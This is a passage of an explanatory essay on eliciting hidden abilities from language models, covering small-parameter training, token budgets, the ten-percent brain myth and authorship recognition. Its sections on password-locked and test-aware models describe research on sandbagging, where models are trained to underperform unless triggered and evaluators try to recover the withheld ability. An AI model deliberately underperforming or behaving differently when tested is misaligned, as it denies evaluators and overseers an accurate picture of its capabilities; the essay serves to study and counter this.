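The size of this gain depends on the starting score. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model starts at 88.2%, a figure Morris and colleagues took from earlier work, and reaches 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. If a different test setup can raise the untrained model's score from 76% to 88%, most of the 15-point gain may be available without training.

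The average over six math tests, most of them harder, is more convincing:

| Trained numbers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training just 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at this size, reaching 83% on GSM8K compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a worked solution has to learn its wording as well as its method, while a reward provides at most one bit per attempt, all of it about whether the attempt succeeded.

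Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason for this difference is that Qwen's original training data included similar problems.

A follow-up, *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), shows that the training method matters little at this scale. A program tries a setting of the coefficients, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model to choose the next setting. Across ten models from four families, with up to four coefficients, this search matched or beat reinforcement learning overall while using about 30% of the training compute.

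### Revealing a skill or teaching one

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether training has elicited an ability or created one. Training elicits an ability if it makes the model more reliable at behavior it could already reach, and creates one if it extends what the model can reach. Knowing the type of training isn't enough to tell which has happened.

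The 13 parameters in this result take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, enough to store about 23 founding years at the 9 bits each worked out earlier. That is too little to hold the rules of arithmetic and the meaning of English word problems, but enough for the sentence "Reason step by step first." This is a strong argument that the model already had the knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest much the same, and that only the model's style has to change, perhaps toward longer answers.

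The argument has a limit, because a short instruction can also combine old skills in a new way. Someone who can add and multiply but has never computed an average needs only one sentence of instruction to do it. Whether that sentence taught them something depends partly on what we mean by "taught".

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, makes this less of a verbal dispute by asking two things about the model before training: whether it can already produce full solutions within a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out the separate steps when it doesn't have to combine them. If it can produce full solutions, training will mostly amplify them. If it can do only the steps, training has to teach it to combine them, and if it can't do the steps either, it has to learn them first. Qu tested this only on artificial tasks with three small models, but the distinction explains how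 careful studies could reach opposite answers.

Pass@k can't always show whether training created an ability or brought out an existing one. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that a behavior that first appears after training may have been absent before, or only very rare. For someone who wants to know what a model could be made to do, this difference matters less than how much it takes to produce the behavior. An ability that anyone can switch on with 26 bytes is available in practice, whether we call the process teaching or elicitation.

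### Models trained to withhold ability

It is hard to check an elicitation method on an ordinary model, because nobody knows the best score the model could reach. Researchers get around this by planting a gap. They train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, which gives them both the score it shows and the score it is capable of. They can then see how much of the difference a method recovers without the password:

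share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 25% when locked and 85% when unlocked, a method that gets it to 82% has recovered 95% of the gap.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several methods in this way, including on a new kind of locked model designed to resist them. Better prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering (adding a fixed push to the model's activations) did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant model. The paper recommends fine-tuning when evaluators can do it.

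Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, revised the verdict on steering. They worked with eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Instead of pushing the activations by a fixed amount, they set part of them to the level found when the model answers honestly. This recovered 94–101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions without changing any weights, about as much as fine-tuning did. (More than 100% means that the model did slightly better than with the password.)

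The locks behaved like switches. Accuracy stayed low until the intervention passed a threshold, then jumped, which would explain why weaker interventions had failed.

But the method recovered only 44% on one of the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, and it failed completely on the more resistant kind of lock. It recovered code-writing ability in models specialized for code but was unreliable on a general one.

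Planted gaps may also be easier to close than natural ones. Le and colleagues needed examples of the model performing honestly to find the right level, and they could get these by using the password. If the underperformance was not planted, an evaluator may have no such examples. The researchers got similar recovery from models that had learned through reinforcement learning, with no password, to do badly when a prompt looked like a test. But they had planted that behavior too, and they knew what triggered it. An intervention fitted to one way of inducing underperformance also generally failed on others.

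In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) distinguish underperformance that developers plant from underperformance that arises from what a model has learned. Their experiments also used the planted kind. Switching off a small share of attention heads recovered some of the lost performance in all four models they tested, though the amount varied by model.

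Most natural elicitation gaps probably involve no withholding. A model may answer too quickly, run out of tokens or never try the approach that works. No single mechanism controls failures like these.

### Budgets that stop too early

Running out of tokens is a common problem in tests of agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools such as a command line. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that success on its cybersecurity tasks kept rising as agents got more tokens. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and they needed at least 30 million for one exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

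A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. AISI measured this effect using time horizons, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

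The limit also distorts comparisons over time, because newer models make better use of a large budget. Over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget than with the smaller one.

AISI therefore treats ability as a curve of score against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound. A flat curve is more informative. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. More tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

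An evaluator can use a token budget for one long attempt or many short ones, but the two aren't interchangeable. Twenty attempts of 2.5 million tokens use as many tokens as one of 50 million, but if a task takes 10 million tokens to finish, all twenty will fail. Pass@k with short attempts would then be zero however large k was. Even when scores level off, that shows only that more of the same won't help, since a different tool or prompt could make them rise again.

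### When a low score means a model can't

A high score proves that a model can do a task, but a low score shows only that the methods tried didn't work. To treat a low score as an upper limit on the model's ability, an evaluator needs an argument that better methods wouldn't have raised it much. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what that argument requires when the evaluator uses fine-tuning.

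The training has to cover whatever would make the model underperform on the test. This is easy if the training and test tasks come from thousands of similar problems, and much harder if there are only a handful of unusual ones. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training doesn't address the underperformance. Training on tasks very similar to the test tasks avoids this, but it may teach the model a skill it didn't have.

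The training signal also has to penalize underperformance. A model trained on human demonstrations may score no higher than the people who wrote them, even if it could do better. Imitation may also hold the model back because its best strategy isn't always the human one. On a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, and a model trained to imitate the experts might lose that advantage. Rewarding results instead of imitation removes the limit only if the graders can tell excellent work from good work.

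Finally, the training has to succeed. Fine-tuning may need more examples than the evaluator has, or it may never produce a strategy that the model would discover on its own during a long task. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

Researchers could answer that question for the password-locked models because they knew the unlocked score. They can't for ordinary models, so confidence in an upper limit comes from trying several strong methods and finding that they level off at about the same score. The limit also becomes less reliable as prompting, tools and training methods improve. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests and restrict access if the score jumps, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

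## Does size or idleness show hidden ability? The arguments tested

Measuring an elicitation gap takes many attempts, large token budgets and sometimes further training, and the result is still only a lower bound on the gap. Inferring a model's hidden ability from its parameter counts would take far less work, and people often try to do this, usually with one of four arguments.

| Starting point | Conclusion |
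|---|---|
| Most parameters are idle on this task | The model could do far better |
| The model is vast and its answers are modest | Much of its ability is hidden |
| Few parameters are active on this task | Nothing much can be hidden |
| Every parameter takes part in the computation | The model has no reserve |

"Most of the network is idle" and "little of the network is active" describe the same fact, but people draw opposite conclusions from it, so at least one of those conclusions must be wrong.

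### Idle parameters as a reserve

The argument that idle parameters form a reserve has three premises:

1. Most of the model's parameters are idle on this task.
2. Someone could put the idle ones to work on it.
3. Their work would make the answers much better.

The claim that most of a network is idle is true if "idle" is clearly defined. The largest open mixture-of-experts models use about 3% to 5% of their parameters for each token, and processing an average token in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model took 2.1% of the pieces.

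Anyone running a mixture-of-experts model can also put at least some of its idle parameters to work by switching on extra experts. The best defense of the argument is that this helped in Gu and colleagues' tests once the experts had been trained to work together, though only by about a point.

The weakest premise is that the extra work would help much. Weights that are idle during a chess question may be idle because they handle French verb endings, which don't help in choosing a move. Switching them on could even make the move worse. Suppose the right move leads its nearest rival by 3 points in the model's scoring, and each of 100 newly active but irrelevant parts shifts that lead by 0.5 points, up or down at random. The total shift is typically about 5 points (0.5 × √100), so the wrong move would score higher about 27% of the time.

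### The ten-percent myth

People have long made the same argument about the brain, in the claim that we use only 10% of it.

People usually trace the claim that we use only 10% of our brains to the American psychologist William James. In *The Energies of Men*, James (1907) wrote that people use "only a small part of our possible mental and physical resources". He was writing about effort and habit, and was in effect claiming that people have an elicitation gap, meaning that they can do more than they usually do. For example, someone who works on past exhaustion may get a second wind, and a country dweller who finds city life impossibly fast can keep up with it after a year or two. He also described a British officer who kept going through the siege of Delhi in 1857 despite scurvy and a badly injured ankle. James gave no percentage there, and he thought these changes in energy were hard to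 translate into neural terms.

The neuroscientist Beyerstein, in *Do we really use only 10 percent of our brains?*, looked for the 10 percent figure in James's work and never found it. By his account, later self-help writers turned a claim about performance, "10 percent of our capacity", into a claim about tissue, "10 percent of our brain". The idea got its biggest boost in 1936, when the journalist Lowell Thomas credited it to James in his preface to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. It is the same mistake to conclude that a model isn't using most of its parameters because it could answer better.

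A misread technical term probably helped spread the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. Early researchers called large areas of the brain "silent cortex". According to *10% Myth, 1% Fact?* (Zimmer, 2003), the term meant only that these areas were quiet during sensation and movement. They become active during other mental tasks, such as making decisions and recalling memories.

The evidence against the myth is strong. Beyerstein points out that losing far less than 90% of the brain is catastrophic, and that destroying any area through stroke or injury seems to cause some loss of function. Surgeons have found no dormant regions when stimulating the brain electrically, and researchers have found none in decades of recordings and scans. In Scientific American's *Do People Only Use 10 Percent of Their Brains?*, the neurologist John Henley says that a person uses 100% of the brain over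 a whole day.

The McGovern Institute's *Do we only use 10 percent of our brain?* mentions that surgeons can remove an entire hemisphere in early childhood and the rest of the brain will rewire to compensate. This doesn't show that the removed hemisphere was idle, just as successful pruning doesn't show that the deleted weights were idle.

#### Few neurons fire strongly at once

There is a true fact close to the myth. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated how many neurons the cortex has the energy to keep active. After fixed costs, he had about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP (the cell's fuel) left per minute for spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send. Each spike uses about 2.2 × 10⁹ of them, and the cortex has about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons:

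3.9 × 10²⁰ / (2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 60) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

A strong signal is about 50 spikes per second, so the budget allows only about one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, even if all the others are silent.

The exact figure is disputed. *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding* rejects it on the grounds that Lennie used the energy per spike in cold-blooded animals, which is higher than in warm-blooded ones. But in Lennie's breakdown, sending the pulse through the neuron accounts for only about 39% of a spike's energy, and most of the rest goes to its effects on other neurons. Even if sending the pulse took no energy, the share would rise only to about one neuron in 190. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a higher average of about one spike per second.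 At that rate, one neuron in 50 could send a strong signal.

It is fairly safe to say that only a few percent of cortical neurons fire strongly at once, but that doesn't mean the others are unused. Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* (2015) explains that some neurons spike rarely because they encode something very specific, and that quiet neurons still receive input, which may affect how the brain processes information. Making them all fire wouldn't add any ability either. Lennie estimates that if cortical neurons averaged 13 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole body normally does.

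#### Where the comparison with networks fails

The comparison between brains and neural networks holds on the main point. In both, a part that is inactive now may be essential a minute later, and activating every part at once does not make either work better.

Brains and artificial networks have inactive neurons for different reasons. The brain has to ration energy, whereas a dense network saves no computation when a neuron is inactive, because it still multiplies by the neuron's outgoing weights. Mixture-of-experts models do save computation by skipping experts, but engineers can run the skipped experts and see what happens. Nobody can lift the cortex's energy limit to run the same test.

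Beyerstein also argues that brain tissue takes so many resources to grow and run that evolution wouldn't have kept a large unused surplus. Ordinary training puts little such pressure on a network, so a network can contain far more unused parts than a brain plausibly could. But when Cetin and colleagues revived dead neurons, accuracy stayed about the same, so those neurons weren't holding hidden ability.

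The brain can also recruit quiet neurons as it learns. Nautilus reports that when a mouse loses a whisker, the less active neurons become more sensitive to the remaining whiskers. A language model needs further training before it can use idle parameters for a new task. Spare parameters may well make that training easier, but having room to learn a skill doesn't mean the model already has it.

### A vast model with modest answers

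The argument from size also has three premises:

1. The model has a vast number of parameters.
2. What it shows is modest.
3. A model that large can do much more than this.

Size is decent evidence of how many obscure facts a model knows. It is little evidence of other abilities, since extra experts can make a model worse at math and small new models often beat large old ones. A parameter count measures how many parameters training could adjust, and training may have made poor use of them.

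#### Predicting many writers

A better version of the argument starts from a model's training. A language model first learns to predict text by millions of people, including physicists, children and chess columnists. To predict them all well, it needs more knowledge than any one of them has. Since 2022, some AI safety researchers have therefore described language models as simulators. On this view, a model produces characters the way the laws of physics in a simulated world produce events. A character can't be more skilled than the model but can be much less skilled, so a character's bad chess is little evidence of how well the model could play.

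Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, goes further and argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The internet may contain a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone writing the list can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model predicting what follows "8,633" has to factor the number, which is harder.

He applies the same reasoning to mistakes. An actress who can predict your errors and reproduce them on stage is not as error-prone as you are. Suppose a student gets 30% of sums wrong. A predictor that knows only this rate has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the next sum will be right. Training would reward it for eliminating that uncertainty by learning to tell in advance which sums the student will miss, which probably requires knowing both the right answers and the student's misconceptions.

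Readers of the post objected that the difficulty of a training task doesn't show what level a model has reached. Yudkowsky concedes this for his own example, since he doesn't expect GPT models to factor products of large primes. His narrower point, that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, still holds. It is a good reply to the claim that models trained on human text can't surpass humans, but it doesn't show that a particular model has done so. In experiments from 2026, stronger models told to imitate a weaker one matched its general level but not its particular answers, which is well short of what Yudkowsky's actress can do.

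#### The model and the Assistant

Chatbots are a harder case because developers train them further to play one character, a helpful assistant. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* treats this character as an important part of how current AI assistants behave, but the company is less sure how complete that explanation is.

Anthropic describes two opposing views of what lies behind the Assistant character. In the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the model has its own agency and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In the "operating system" view, the model is a simulation engine with no goals of its own, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation.

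Both views allow for hidden ability. A shoggoth might withhold ability deliberately. A simulation engine might leave ability unused because its version of the Assistant character lacks it. Neither view helps estimate how much ability, if any, is hidden on a given task.

#### Breadth is not unused depth

The main objection to the argument from many writers is that it shows breadth, and breadth need not mean that the model could do better at any one thing. Here are invented scores for four characters played by one model:

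| Character | Chess | French | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess columnist | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| French novelist | 15 | 90 | 10 |
| Tax lawyer | 20 | 25 | 70 |
| Assistant | 60 | 90 | 70 |

Someone who has spoken only to the novelist would be right to suspect that the model can do more than they have seen. But the Assistant already matches the best character in French and tax law, and trails only in chess, by 20 points. A prompt that calls up the columnist would close that gap. Adding a thousand more characters would reveal more chess skill only if one of them played better than the columnist.

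#### Recognizing authors from their prose

Recognizing who wrote a text is the most interesting candidate for an ability that this kind of training produced and ordinary tests missed. When the researcher Eric Drexler tried the base version of GPT-4 as a writing assistant, it reportedly identified him from his writing. In another early report, it continued a programmer's draft blog post and, after about two rounds, produced a link containing her name. People who study language models call this "truesight", and the *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists reports of it up to 2026.

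Recent reports concern finished chatbots. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from unpublished text, some of it from her high school years. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes a similar test by the columnist Megan McArdle. The model needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to name her, but as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed some telltale details. Piper and McArdle are well known, but *Claude knows who you are* reports the same result for someone who claims to be among the least-known people writing online.

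Training a model to predict text should teach it to infer who is writing, because knowing this makes the next word easier to guess. A test with fixed questions and answers would probably not reveal this ability. Some chatbots also decline to guess when a question seems too speculative, which would hide it further.

But the evidence is mostly reports of successes. If a thousand people tried the test and only the fifty whom the model recognized wrote about it, the reports would look much the same. A model can also identify an author from the topic of a passage, without any sensitivity to style.

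Results also vary between model versions. In the discussion of *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one commenter found that performance at naming authors had dropped compared with Opus 4.7 on a small set of samples. Another took such changes to mean that chat training determines whether models show this ability, and that they had probably had it for longer than people realized. That is plausible, but a model that stops naming authors may also have lost some of the ability.

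### Few active parameters, so nothing hidden

Someone who wants to rule out hidden ability may start from sparse activity instead:

1. The model does this task with a small part of its parameters.
2. The rest contribute nothing to the task.
3. Parameters that contribute nothing now would contribute nothing under any other prompt or setting.

This reasoning could sometimes be sound. If hundreds of varied prompts all relied on the same few parts, and changing the others never affected the score, that would be real evidence that the model had no hidden ability. But one measurement of activity covers only the inputs tested, and the claim that other prompts wouldn't use other parts is usually just an assumption.

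A small switch is enough to break it. Suppose a model has a large group of ReLU neurons that plays excellent chess, and everything it needs to know about the position reaches it through one neuron, which outputs

ReLU(x − 100q)

Here x carries the information about the position, and q is 0 if the prompt contains a password and 1 otherwise. If x is 3, the neuron outputs 3 with the password. Without it, the sum is −97, which ReLU turns into 0. The chess neurons then receive nothing and stay off, assuming they have no other inputs. An observer would see few active neurons and poor chess. Changing one weight from −100 to 0 would restore all the skill.

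Researchers have trained models to withhold an ability until they see a password, and in some of these models the password worked like a switch. The nearest equivalent in models that nobody trained to underperform may be a finding from Anthropic. *Assistant axis* identified a single direction in the activations of several open-weight models that is associated with Assistant-like behavior. Limiting how far the activations can move along it keeps a model from drifting into other characters, so one direction can influence a great deal of behavior at once. However, the finding is about character and is not evidence that the direction holds back any skill.

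### Every parameter is busy, so there is no reserve

The opposite starting point leads to the same denial of hidden ability, in just two premises:

1. A dense model multiplies by essentially every parameter for every token.
2. A reserve of ability would have to consist of parameters that the model doesn't compute with.

A dense model uses all of its parameters on every input, so nobody can improve its answers by switching on more of them. It could still have hidden ability, because hidden ability doesn't have to consist of unused parameters.

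Suppose a dense model can do one addition per forward pass and gets it right 99% of the time. It fails when asked for the sum of eight numbers in a single pass. If it writes down each running total, it can do the seven additions one at a time and get the right sum 93% of the time (0.99⁷). Each pass uses every parameter in both cases, so the improvement comes from the additional steps.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45% on competition problems without written reasoning and 90.6% with it, so the same weights did much better, although Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether the model is dense. The password example also works in a dense model. While the switch is off, the model still uses the chess neurons' weights in its calculations, but it multiplies them by zero.

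### Are current models in an overhang?

None of these arguments shows whether hidden ability is rare or common. That question belongs to a separate dispute about whether current models have an overhang of ability that nobody has elicited yet. The positions below date from around the time of OpenAI's GPT-5, and neither side relies on parameter counts.

Believers in an overhang expect people to keep discovering abilities in newer models after release, as they did with GPT-3. Prompts, tools and sampling methods will keep improving, so in three years people will probably know how to get more out of today's models. If so, a model that seems safely below a danger threshold may already be past it.

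The main reply is that, since GPT-4, reinforcement learning on tasks such as math and coding has brought out much of the hidden ability that is easy to reach. On this view, the overhang has shrunk or stayed about the same, though the success of reasoning models does show that it was large before this training. Using far more computation on each answer might still produce results 6 to 12 months early, but would often be too expensive to be practical.

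This reply also includes a way to estimate how much ability is still hidden. Messy tasks with no clear measure of success are harder to train on, so models may well underperform on them. An evaluator can measure how well a model does on tasks it was trained for, and cautiously assume that better elicitation would raise its performance on messy tasks to the same level. However, it is not obvious how to match difficulty across such different tasks.

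Some people doubt that much ability is hidden even there. They ask for a concrete task that current models fail but could complete with better elicitation, and say that many failures, such as on difficult bugs in unfamiliar code, look like a lack of intelligence. They also point out that a prompt tailored to one task contains some of its author's thinking, so the model shouldn't get all the credit. Those who believe in hidden ability answer that being unable to name an example today proves little, because nobody could have listed GPT-3's later uses in advance.

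A better test, proposed by one participant, is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people elicited them as well as possible. If a year-old model with today's prompts and tools came close to a new one, much of the year's apparent progress would have come from better elicitation. If it stayed far behind, the new model's training must have added ability.

Evidence on coding favors the skeptics. By one estimate in the dispute, Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a software bug-fixing test when given a single basic tool and 74% in a fuller setup, a real but modest gap. The believers have a better case on running a business. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop, the model made many mistakes, and the company thought better instructions and tools could prevent many of them.

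AISI's more recent measurements suggest that the reserve from extra computation can be larger than the reply implies. With a larger token budget, the best models' time horizon rose from 2 hours to 14, which is 2.8 doublings. At the rate found for software tasks, one doubling every 182 days, that equals about 17 months of progress. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the smaller budget was tight. Still, it shows that the same model can have a large overhang at one budget and a small one at another.

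So the reply is convincing for tasks that developers train on heavily and test with generous budgets. It is much weaker for messy tasks, tight budgets and abilities that nobody has thought to look for. A claim that models in general are or aren't in an overhang doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Evidence about a named model and a named task

A claim of hidden ability can be tested once it specifies a model, a task and a budget. For example, someone might claim that DeepSeek-V4-Pro can recognize authors much better than its chat version shows. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* suggested starting by asking the chat version directly who wrote a passage, and giving the base version the same passage formatted as a blog post that stops just before the author's name.

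A fair test would use passages that have never been online, with names and obvious personal details removed. The evaluator would choose the authors beforehand and report every failure. Each version should get one guess per passage, because a model allowed a hundred guesses could succeed by listing the best-known bloggers. If the test had 200 passages by 200 authors, and the chat version named 20 of them (10%) while the base version named 90 (45%), the gap would be 35 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Chance would be unlikely to explain a gap that large.

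The evaluator could check this by briefly fine-tuning the chat version on passages by one group of authors and testing it on another group. This training can teach the model to make a guess but can't teach it the second group's style, so any improvement on that group would have to draw on knowledge the model already had.

| Test | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Base version completes the author's name | It names many more authors than the chat version | It names no more |
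| Brief fine-tuning on other authors | The model improves on authors it didn't train on | It improves only on authors it trained on |
| More tokens for reasoning | The score keeps rising | The score stays flat, and other methods level off near it |
| Passages on topics the author isn't known for | Most of the gap remains | The gap disappears |

A single result in the right-hand column would be weak evidence against a large gap, because the fault might lie in the method. Several such results would make a large gap unlikely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameter counts would be the same whatever the test results were.
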